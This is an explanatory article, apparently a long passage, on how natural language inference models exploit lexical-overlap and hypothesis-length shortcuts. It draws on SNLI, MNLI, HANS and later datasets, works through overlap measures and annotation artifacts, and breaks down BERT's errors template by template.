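# Length and lexical-overlap shortcuts in natural language inference models

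## What are the length and overlap shortcuts in natural language inference?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A system reads a given sentence, the premise, together with a second sentence, the hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction that it is false given the premise, and neutral that the premise leaves the matter open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators a compact example. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", and each label has its own hypothesis:

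| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

The labels follow ordinary human judgement, which is looser than formal logic. Almost any reader of the premise would infer "outdoors", even though a field could be inside a roofed stadium.

A model can get many such pairs right without working out what the sentences mean. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that doesn't. In NLI, researchers suspect two such rules in particular. One favours entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, and the other favours it when the hypothesis is short. The evidence is much stronger for the overlap rule than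 for the length rule.

These shortcuts matter in practice because NLI models now check the output of other AI systems. *HalluScan* (2026) uses an NLI classifier to score whether the claims in a generated answer follow from the available evidence. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, split generated text into small claims and pass each to a compact entailment model. An overlap shortcut would let through errors such as a false claim that uses the source's own words but swaps the roles of two people.

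Most of the evidence comes from three English datasets. SNLI, which Bowman and colleagues released, has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres of speech and writing, and its hypotheses were collected in much the same way as SNLI's. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set generated from templates to catch models that rely on overlap. It has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailment, and every word in each hypothesis also occurs in its premise.

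### From a sentence pair to a label

Most classifiers in this literature are pre-trained models fine-tuned on NLI data. The usual example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced. In pre-training, it learns from unlabelled text, chiefly by predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning then adjusts all of its parameters on labelled pairs.

For NLI, the premise and hypothesis enter as one sequence, with a separator between them and a special marker at the front. The network turns that marker into a vector, C, which stands for the whole pair. In the smaller version of BERT, C has 768 components. Fine-tuning adds just one new layer, a weight matrix W with a row for each label. Multiplying C by W gives three scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

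p(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over all three labels

For instance, scores of 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers "entailment" with a confidence of 0.67, the probability of the label it chose. The formula does not guarantee that a classifier is right 67% of the time when its confidence is 0.67. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that modern networks' confidence often does not match their accuracy. For large language models, "confidence" can also mean the certainty a model states when prompted, which Yuan and colleagues asked for as a percentage.

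Many studies of overlap merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment. The line between the two is often unclear. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report a sinking boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. These sentences contradict each other if both describe the same event and are neutral if they may describe different events, but the hypothesis does not follow in either case. McCoy and colleagues had the same difficulty with "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge", since the actor may also have helped the judge, though the premise suggests otherwise.

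Two methods convert a three-label classifier's output to entailment or non-entailment, and they can disagree. The first takes the most probable label, then counts neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. The second adds the neutral and contradiction probabilities before comparing the total with entailment. If the probabilities are 0.45 for entailment, 0.30 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction, the first method gives entailment and the second gives non-entailment, at 0.55. McCoy and colleagues used the first method and found that the choice made little difference, because their models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label. Training the models on merged labels from the start also gave similar results.

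Merging neutral and contradiction into one label changes what an accuracy figure means, because a model that calls a neutral pair a contradiction is wrong under three labels but right under two. A model that always answers non-entailment can also score well. On SNLI with merged labels, Bowman and colleagues report 66% accuracy for always guessing the more common label. For this reason, the studies that matter most here report per-class accuracy, the share of examples with a given true label that the model labels correctly. A model that answers entailment to everything in HANS has an overall accuracy of 50%, the same as expected from random guessing. Per-class accuracy distinguishes it from guessing, because the model scores 100% on entailment and 0% on non-entailment.

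### Measuring lexical overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, write it as

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

where h is the set of words in the hypothesis and p the set of words in the premise. The value runs from 0, when the sentences share no word, to 1, which is full overlap.

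The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" has four distinct words (the, actor, paid, judge), and all four occur in the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", so the overlap is 4/4 = 1. In the example with the dogs in the field and the puppies chasing a stick, the hypothesis has eight distinct words, and three of them ("are", "running" and "a") occur in the premise, so the overlap is 3/8, or about 0.38.

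The measure is deliberately asymmetric. Extra words in the premise do not lower it, so a short hypothesis taken from a very long premise still has full overlap. Jaccard similarity, a common alternative, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined, so a long premise lowers it. The sentence pair about the actor and the judge has a Jaccard similarity of only 4/6, because "was" and "by" count toward the total.

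Repeated words cause a less obvious discrepancy. One of Rajaee and colleagues' examples pairs the premise "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" with the hypothesis "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game". The only shared word is "a", which the hypothesis uses twice. The formula uses sets, so it gives an overlap of 1/13. Rajaee and colleagues report 1/14, which fits a count in which a repeated word scores only as many times as it appears in the premise. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), which presents a tool for analysing the errors of language models, defines overlap as the proportion of one text's tokens that also occur in the other. Both uses of "a" then count, giving 2/14, nearly twice the set-based value.

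| Pair | Distinct words | Every token | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and judge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Dogs and puppies | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Poker and card game | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Differences of this size rarely matter at full overlap, where the first two counts agree, but they do matter when someone applies one study's threshold to another study's data. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) sets "high" lexical overlap at more than 0.8 and "low" at less than 0.2. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports an average Jaccard similarity of 0.41 for its entailment pairs, which does not mean that 41% of the hypothesis words come from the premise.

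### The two rules

The strict form of the overlap rule predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues illustrate it with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The rule is right when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrong when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises contain exactly the same words, so no rule that ignores word order can distinguish them. Plausibility doesn't help either, because McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which either person could sensibly pay the other.

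They also tested two narrower versions of the overlap rule. The first accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so it accepts "The actor danced" given "The doctor near the actor danced". The second accepts any hypothesis that is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause, so it concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Every hypothesis these rules accept has full overlap with the premise, so both are special cases of the overlap rule.

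Looser versions replace "every word" with an overlap threshold such as 0.8. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* adds a rule that overlap below 0.2 indicates neutral. A model that follows the strict rule has an entailment bias on full-overlap pairs, meaning it predicts entailment too often. Rajaee and colleagues use the term "reverse bias" for predicting non-entailment too often when overlap is low.

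The length rule predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is short. A cut-off of seven tokens is reasonable, since Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that 60% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI have seven tokens or fewer. For example, the SNLI premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the six-word hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", so the rule is right. Another SNLI pair has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". The rule predicts entailment because the hypothesis has only four words, but the correct label is contradiction.

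Neither of these hypotheses has high overlap (0.33 and 0.50), so they help separate the two rules. This is often harder. For example, deleting words from a premise produces a hypothesis that is shorter than the premise and fully overlaps with it. A model that answers "entailment" could be following either rule, or it could have understood the sentence.

### Three different claims

Discussions of these shortcuts often conflate three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that a feature is correlated with a label in the data, that a model's predictions follow the feature, and that the feature caused a particular mistake.

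Counting examples is enough to show that a feature correlates with a label in the data, without using an NLI model. Gururangan and colleagues did this for both features and found, for instance, that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with five tokens or fewer are entailments.

A correlation of this kind is not always a flaw in the dataset. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, in an example that has both the feature and the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither. In their example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher", "doctor" to "guard", or "paid" to "liked"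 in the hypothesis makes it neutral. Only a near-synonymous change, as in "An actor paid the doctor", keeps the entailment. Overlap therefore has a high probability of necessity, but it is not sufficient, as the example of the actor and the judge shows. A good model should use shared words but not rely on them alone.

Yuan and colleagues note that adding a universally true statement to a sentence preserves its logical relations, so appending "and green is not red" lengthens a hypothesis without changing the correct label. By this test, hypothesis length looks much closer to an irrelevant feature than overlap does.

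Testing whether a model's predictions follow the feature requires examples where the shortcut and the correct label disagree. HANS contains such examples for overlap, and the four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI predicted entailment for nearly every pair in HANS. However, a low score can have causes other than the overlap shortcut. Joshi and colleagues point out that the non-entailment pairs in HANS require knowledge of constructions, such as the passive, that are rare in MNLI. They found that RoBERTa-large was right on 56% of those pairs but on 94% of the high-overlap non-entailment pairs in MNLI. Most HANS sentences are also short, so a model that followed the length rule would fail there too. Rajaee and colleagues' results on SNLI favour the overlap explanation, because SNLI hypotheses average only about eight tokens, yet the strong lean towards entailment appeared only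 at full overlap.

It is hardest to establish that the feature caused a particular error. In question answering, for example, Wu and colleagues found that a model called BiDAF was almost as accurate when the text contained a distractor, meaning a second name or number of the same type as the answer (79%), as it was on questions with this type of answer in general (80%). Researchers had commonly blamed distractors for the model's errors, and 192 errors fitted that explanation. When Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen phrase in each of these cases with a meaningless symbol, the model switched to the correct answer in only 48% of them. In the rest, it either chose another wrong answer or selected the symbol that had replaced its original choice.

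The same test applies to NLI. Suppose a classifier predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". Changing the hypothesis to "The performer paid the judge" lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.75 but doesn't change the correct label. If the classifier now predicts non-entailment, overlap probably contributed to the original error. If it still predicts entailment, it may be unable to process the passive, or an overlap of 0.75 may still be high enough to trigger the same prediction. Only further edits could distinguish between these explanations.

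## Why do short and overlapping hypotheses so often carry the entailment label?

Short and overlapping hypotheses often carry the entailment label partly because of how people wrote them and partly because of the nature of entailment. The writing process accounts for most of the link between length and entailment. Overlap would be linked to entailment even in sentence pairs that nobody wrote for an inference dataset.

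### One premise, three hypotheses

Each SNLI worker read a photo caption, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Bowman and colleagues asked for all three, which balanced the labels. They set no minimum length and accepted noun phrases as well as full sentences. The roughly 2,500 workers mostly wrote just enough to make the judgement clear. Hypotheses averaged 8.3 tokens and premises 14.1. Williams and colleagues made the same three requests for MNLI, but gave workers a line of text instead of a caption.

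Writers have less freedom with entailed hypotheses than with neutral or contradictory ones. They can make a hypothesis neutral by adding almost any plausible detail, and they can contradict a caption in many ways, but an entailed hypothesis may contain only what the premise already supports. Entailment also seems to be the easiest label to get wrong. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) checked the SNLI hypotheses for 100 premises and agreed with 95% of the neutral labels and 96% of the contradiction labels, but only 87% of the entailment labels.

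A worker can write an entailed sentence quickly and fairly safely by deleting words from the premise or replacing them with broader ones. Deletion turns "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" into "A woman is holding an umbrella", and the worker doesn't have to invent anything. Gururangan and colleagues found signs of generalisation throughout SNLI, where entailed hypotheses favour broad words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", approximations such as "at least", and gender-neutral words for people. One worker read "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The instructions may have encouraged generalising, because their example for two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors", which generalises both the dogs and the field and drops the number.

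A hypothesis made purely by deletion has full overlap with its premise, but generalisation lowers the overlap. "There are animals outdoors" shares only "are" with the dogs caption, an overlap of 0.25. Both methods tend to produce short sentences. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer, because workers often made them by adding a detail or a purpose. For the bamboo seller, the neutral hypothesis was that she is selling sticks "to help provide for her family".

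Language models also generalise when given the same job. Proebsting and Poliak gave several of them SNLI's instructions with the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness". GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors" and Llama 2 wrote "There are people outdoors", while the SNLI worker had written "There are two women outdoors". Low pay and haste therefore don't fully explain the strategy, although the models were also given the example about the dogs and may have copied it.

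### Why deleting words usually preserves truth

Deletion is safe so often because of monotonicity. This concept comes from natural logic, the study of inferences that depend directly on a sentence's wording and structure. *HELP* (2019), a dataset for testing this kind of reasoning, defines monotonicity by which substitutions keep a sentence true. A more general phrase can replace a more specific one in an upward monotone position, while only the reverse substitution is safe in a downward monotone position.

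Removing a modifier usually makes a phrase more general. All angry tourists are tourists, so "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer", an example from McCoy and colleagues. Whoever did the helping belongs to the larger group as well. (A few adjectives misbehave, since a fake passport is not a passport.)

Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so the shorter sentence entails the longer one. "No angry tourists helped the lawyer" does not entail "No tourists helped the lawyer", because some calm tourists may have helped, but the second sentence does entail the first. Conditionals behave similarly. If the lawyer leaves whenever angry tourists arrive, it doesn't follow that the lawyer leaves whenever tourists arrive.

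"Every" is trickier because it creates one position of each kind. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) uses the sentence "Every person bought a movie ticket". The part after the verb is upward, so the sentence entails that every person bought a ticket. The noun after "every" is downward, so it also entails that every young person bought a movie ticket, but we could not infer from that conclusion alone whether older people bought one. "All" works in the same way. *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013) gives the example that if all dogs bark, then all dogs make sounds, but they need not all bark at cars.

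The table gives the consequences for someone who deletes a modifier from a simple sentence.

| Determiner | Deleting from the noun phrase it introduces | Deleting from the rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| some, several, many | Safe | Safe |
| every, all | Unsafe | Safe |
| most | Unsafe | Safe |
| no, few | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| exactly two | Unsafe | Unsafe |

*NeuralLog* (2021), an inference system that combines logical rules with a neural network, applies the principle mechanically by deleting modifiers in upward positions of a parsed sentence and inserting them in downward ones. The insertions produce entailed hypotheses that are longer than their premises and contain new words, so entailment does not logically require a hypothesis to be short or to repeat the premise.

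Deleting a whole clause follows the same pattern. "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails that the actor slept, but the inference fails if "before" is replaced with "if" or "unless". Similarly, "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" entails neither of its clauses. McCoy and colleagues built many of the non-entailment pairs in HANS from such constructions. Photo captions rarely use them. Captions mostly report that a man, two dogs or some children are doing something, and nearly every position in such sentences is upward-entailing. A worker who shortened a caption without thinking about logic would therefore usually have written an entailed hypothesis.

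### How strong the two cues are in SNLI

Gururangan and colleagues report that 60% of entailed SNLI hypotheses have seven tokens or fewer, while neutral ones have a median of nine. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. Full overlap with the premise is rarer than short length but much more strongly associated with entailment. They found it in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

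The 60% is the share of entailments that are short, not the share of short hypotheses that are entailments. The second figure also depends on how many neutral and contradiction hypotheses are short. Suppose that 30% of neutral hypotheses and 50% of contradictions had seven tokens or fewer (invented numbers). A hypothesis this short would then have a 60/(60 + 30 + 50), or 43%, chance of being an entailment.

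For full overlap, the published figures are enough to do the calculation. Imagine 3,000 SNLI pairs, 1,000 with each label. Full overlap occurs in 88 of the 1,000 entailments and in 4 of the 2,000 other pairs, so

P(entailment given full overlap) = 88 / (88 + 4) ≈ 0.96

A rule that predicts entailment at full overlap would thus be right about 96% of the time on SNLI when it applies, though rounding in the 0.2% figure could change that result by about a percentage point. But the rule would apply to only 92 of the 3,000 pairs, about 3%, and would miss more than 90% of the entailments.

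A very short hypothesis is a much weaker sign of entailment than full overlap. When labels are balanced, a third of all hypotheses are entailed, compared with about half of those with at most five tokens. Shortness therefore roughly doubles the odds of entailment, from 1:2 to 1:1, while full overlap multiplies them by 44, from 1:2 to 22:1.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the length difference may have arisen because workers wrote many entailed hypotheses by removing words from the premise. But by their figures, even if every fully overlapping entailment had seven tokens or fewer, these would make up only 15% (8.8/60) of the short entailments. Some workers no doubt deleted words and then changed one or two others, and the count would miss these cases. Still, most short entailments in SNLI contain at least one word not in the premise, so generalising must have contributed a good deal.

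### Rarer support and rarer exceptions in MNLI

MNLI has longer and more varied premises, and full overlap is less common there. McCoy and colleagues searched its 392,702 training pairs for cases relevant to the overlap rule and its two narrower versions. Each row of their counts includes the cases in the rows below it.

| Rule | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share supporting |
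|---|---|---|---|
| Every word occurs in the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Unbroken run of premise words | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Only 0.6% of the MNLI training set has full overlap, by McCoy and colleagues' count. These pairs make up about 1.6% of the entailments and 0.1% of the other pairs, so full overlap multiplies the odds of entailment by about 17, compared with 44 in SNLI. The exact rate of overlap depends on the counting method and the part of the dataset. Williams and colleagues report that 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses differ from their premises only by deletion, against 2.5% in SNLI. Their MNLI figure is slightly higher than McCoy and colleagues' 0.6%, even though deletion is only one form of full overlap.

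In 133 of the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get all 133 right by learning that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, without learning anything about word order. It can then still predict entailment for every other full-overlap pair, including those where two people have swapped roles.

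That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000. In one, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis reverses the relation, making accuracy a subcategory of consistency. In another, Enron executives "were free to exercise their stock options" in the premise but only "were free to exercise" in the hypothesis. In a third, the hypothesis states as fact a claim that a columnist had argued for. McCoy and colleagues think such cases are probably too rare to keep a model from learning the rule. They also conjecture that data collected this way generally has this shortage, since MNLI already covers several genres.

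### Length in other datasets

Shortness does not seem to be a natural mark of entailment, because such a mark would appear wherever people write hypotheses, and this one is already faint in MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues describe length as a less significant cue there than in SNLI. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) reports that contradictions are slightly shorter than entailments on average in a sample of about 3,000 MNLI pairs. The table lists these averages alongside those for three other datasets. Lengths can be compared only within a row, because the datasets differ in language and tokenization.

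| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI sample | 9.7 | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| MedNLI | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| CMNLI | 17.1 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| OCNLI | 10.7 | 11.9 | 11.0 |

*Mean hypothesis length in tokens*

MedNLI takes its premises from hospital notes. Its hypotheses were written by physicians who, like the crowd workers, wrote one for each label. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found a median hypothesis length of five tokens for all three labels and concluded that length did not help to distinguish them. Yet the physicians also generalised in much the same way as the crowd workers, turning a specific drug such as clindamycin into "antibiotic". Generalising therefore does not by itself produce a length difference, at least when all the hypotheses are already so short that entailed ones could hardly be shorter.

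Short hypotheses are only weakly associated with entailment in the two Chinese datasets, CMNLI and OCNLI. CMNLI consists largely of translated MNLI-style pairs, while OCNLI was written in Chinese. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Quality over Quantity*, report how each label's hypotheses are distributed across length bands. In OCNLI, 8.3% of entailments have five tokens or fewer, compared with 4.6% of neutral hypotheses and 6.2% of contradictions. With equal numbers of each label, a hypothesis that short would be an entailment 43% of the time. In CMNLI, the shortest band runs up to ten tokens, and the same calculation gives 36% for entailment and 41% for contradiction. Neutral hypotheses are the longest in both datasets, as they are in SNLI and MNLI, which fits the idea that workers make them by adding details.

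In SEA-NLI, the dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, entailed hypotheses tend to be the longest and neutral ones the shortest, which reverses the usual pattern. GPT-5.2 wrote the first drafts under an explicit limit that hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words. *SEA-NLI* tests for a remaining cue with a rule that labels the longest hypotheses entailment, the middle ones contradiction and the shortest neutral. On the unfiltered drafts, the rule scored 51% on weighted F1, which combines precision and recall across the labels and would be around 33% for random guessing on balanced data. It scored 39% on the dataset's normal set and 54% on its hard set, though the hard set contains disproportionately many entailments. A model that had learned from SNLI to label short hypotheses entailment would do badly here, while one that had learned the opposite would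 get some undeserved credit.

### Changing how people write, or removing the writer

Several groups have changed how the data is collected, and their results separate length from overlap more clearly than comparisons between existing datasets do. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) hired 19 professional annotators and gave them regular feedback. Among other things, they discouraged the annotators from consistently writing shorter hypotheses for entailments than for contradictions. In the baseline, annotators wrote three hypotheses in empty boxes, as for MNLI. In one variant they worked from a whole paragraph, in another they edited a copy of the premise, and in a third they edited a different but similar sentence.

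The next table gives the mean length of entailed and neutral hypotheses and an estimate of how much of each came from the premise. The estimate is 1 minus the ratio of the mean number of new tokens to the mean length, so it approximates average lexical overlap.

| Procedure | Length, entailment | Length, neutral | Overlap, entailment | Overlap, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | 10.6 | 10.5 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
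| Paragraph as premise | 13.0 | 12.9 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Edit the premise | 15.0 | 17.0 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 12.6 | 13.0 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

With empty boxes, the length difference between entailed and neutral hypotheses nearly disappeared, and contradictions were only slightly shorter, at 10.2 tokens. The feedback is a likely reason, although these premises also came from Wikipedia instead of MNLI's sources. Overlap still differed by 0.21. Editing the premise cut that gap to under 0.1, since all three hypotheses now began as the same sentence, but it made neutral hypotheses two tokens longer than entailed ones. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues remark that neither editing method tends to show a clear relationship between overlap and label. However, the second method's neutral hypotheses contain on average nearly twice as many new tokens as its entailed ones (6.2 against 3.2),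 which suggests a relationship for that method.

A fourth variant showed annotators a second, similar premise and asked them to write one sentence true only of the first premise and one false only of the first. It produced the shortest hypotheses of any variant, at 7.9 tokens for entailments and 7.7 for contradictions, so short hypotheses need not differ much in length by label.

Ordinary crowd workers can avoid the length difference too. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) collected MNLI-style pairs over five weekly rounds, and linguists inspected each batch for patterns that a model could exploit. Hypothesis length did not appear to differ by label in any group, including the one that worked without the linguists' guidance, so the researchers never needed a rule about it. They did offer small bonuses for hypotheses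 that used only the premise's words or none of them. An entailment with no shared words earned more than a neutral sentence with none, because it was harder to write. That difficulty suggests one reason why workers left to themselves reuse the premise's words when they need an entailment.

Vania and colleagues went further and used software instead of writers to produce the hypotheses. One procedure searched news or Wikipedia text for pairs of similar sentences. Another took matching Wikipedia sentences in English and a foreign language and translated the foreign one into English. Crowd workers only chose the labels. Overlap became much more informative about the label, which suggests that it is not merely a bad habit of people who write hypotheses. In the news data, when workers wrote the hypotheses, average Jaccard similarity was 0.24 for entailments and 0.18 for each of the other labels.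 When software found them, it was 0.47 for entailments and 0.22 and 0.23 for the other labels.

The search procedure favoured pairs with shared words, which may have exaggerated the difference in overlap between labels. The translation procedure had no such selection step, and overlap was still higher for entailment (0.41) than for neutral (0.25) or contradiction (0.20). Two independently written sentences that share most of their words often report the same fact, so one tends to follow from the other. Hypothesis length barely varied by label in the pairs found by search, and in the translated pairs the entailed hypotheses were the longest, at 18.6 tokens against 16.0 for neutral and 14.2 for contradiction.

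Even a direct ban on overlap only partly works. The instructions for *SEA-NLI* forbade high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, and its creators then rewrote pairs that simple classifiers could solve. In the finished dataset, entailments still have the highest average Jaccard similarity, ahead of contradictions at 0.34 and neutral pairs at 0.30. A rule that ranks hypotheses by overlap alone scored 57% on the unfiltered drafts and 54% on the normal set, but 40% on the hard set, which contains the pairs that had needed rewriting.

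## Do classifiers predict entailment whenever a hypothesis reuses the premise's words?

Classifiers trained on MNLI nearly always predict entailment when every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. If even one word is new, most of that bias disappears, at least in BERT and later models. When the two sentences share few words, the same classifiers tend to predict non-entailment. The evidence for full overlap comes mainly from HANS, and the evidence for lower overlap comes from ordinary SNLI and MNLI pairs.

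### How HANS tests for the overlap rule

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around the overlap rule, which they call the lexical overlap heuristic, and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence heuristic applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of premise words. The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic and applies when that run is a complete grammatical unit.

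Each heuristic has five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, for 30 templates in all. One of them is "The N1 P the N2 V → The N2 V", with slots for two nouns, a preposition and a verb. Filling the slots produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". In the first sentence, the lawyer ran, not the actor. Each template supplied 1,000 pairs.

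| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. | The banker saw the actor. | Entailment |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | Non-entailment |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. | The student called the judge. | Entailment |
| Subsequence | The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. | Non-entailment |
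| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. | The judges shouted. | Entailment |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | Non-entailment |

McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of pairs separate. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is a subsequence of its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence group is a constituent of its premise. Each group's score therefore covers only pairs to which the narrower heuristics do not apply.

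HANS also controls for plausibility. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. The core vocabulary of HANS prevents this because any of its nouns can sensibly be the subject of any of its verbs, or the object of any transitive one.

The second control concerns verbs that can take either a noun or a whole clause. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but it would be unfair to expect a model to recognize this if its training data only contained "believe" followed by a noun. McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every construction the template needs. This ensures that the verbs appear in training, but not that the whole sentence pattern does, and Joshi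 and colleagues object to HANS for this reason.

### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, three of which process sentences in different ways. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words between the two sentences without using their order. ESIM processes the words in sequence. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The fourth model is the smaller version of BERT.

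| Model | MNLI test set | Entailment: lexical / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailment: lexical / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

All four models were nearly perfect on examples where the heuristics give the right answer. On non-entailment examples, nine of the twelve scores were below 10%. Random guessing would give about 50% on both labels, so scores close to zero are evidence of a bias toward predicting entailment, not just of poor comprehension.

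The size of the failure varies between training runs and settings. BERT-base scored 12.9% on the non-entailment half of HANS when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it, while Rajaee and colleagues report an average of 29.3% for their fine-tuned BERT-base. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and found that it scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailment pairs in the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent groups, respectively.

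The bias also appeared outside the HANS templates. McCoy and colleagues tested their BERT model on another group's comparison sentences, in which the hypothesis swaps the two things compared. In one pair, the premise is that a cat "is not more nasty than" a dog, and the hypothesis is that the dog is not more nasty than the cat. BERT classified all the entailment pairs correctly, but only 28% of the short non-entailment pairs and 26% of the long ones. Many of these sentences are semantically odd, so they are a less careful test than HANS, but they don't share its vocabulary or sentence patterns.

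### BERT's uneven failures

BERT's results differ greatly between constructions, which its averages don't show. The next table pairs each non-entailment template with an entailment template of similar structure, where HANS has one. For example, it pairs the "if" template with one that uses words such as "because", and the "or" template with one that uses "and".

| Non-entailment example | BERT on entailment counterpart | BERT on non-entailment |
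|---|---|---|
| The judge called the lawyer → The lawyer called the judge | none | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 100% | 0% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 100% | 25% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 77% | 39% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced → The doctor resigned | 100% | 49% |
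| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 100% | 0% |
| The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept → The artist slept | 100% | 1% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 100% | 8% |

BERT predicted entailment every time the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. It also predicted entailment for every pair with a passive sentence, whether or not the hypothesis correctly stated who did what to whom.

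The 39% accuracy on conjunctions (two nouns joined by "and") overstates how well BERT recognizes non-entailment. BERT also predicted non-entailment for 23% of the conjunction pairs that were entailments, only 16 percentage points below its rate for the pairs that were not. Part of the 39% seems to come from a general tendency to predict non-entailment for these sentences.

The 49% on clauses under "if" and similar words is more impressive, because BERT predicted entailment for all the matching pairs with "because", so it had evidently learned something about the difference between these words. But when the hypothesis was the other clause of the same conditional, as in "The lawyer danced", BERT was wrong every time. This would fit a model that had learned to predict non-entailment for the clause directly after "if", but not how conditionals work more generally.

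In the subsequence group, BERT scored at most 10% on any template. Several of these templates produce garden-path sentences, which readers initially parse incorrectly. In "The senators paid in the office danced", the senators received money rather than paying it. People also have trouble with some sentences of this type.

### What the comparison of architectures shows

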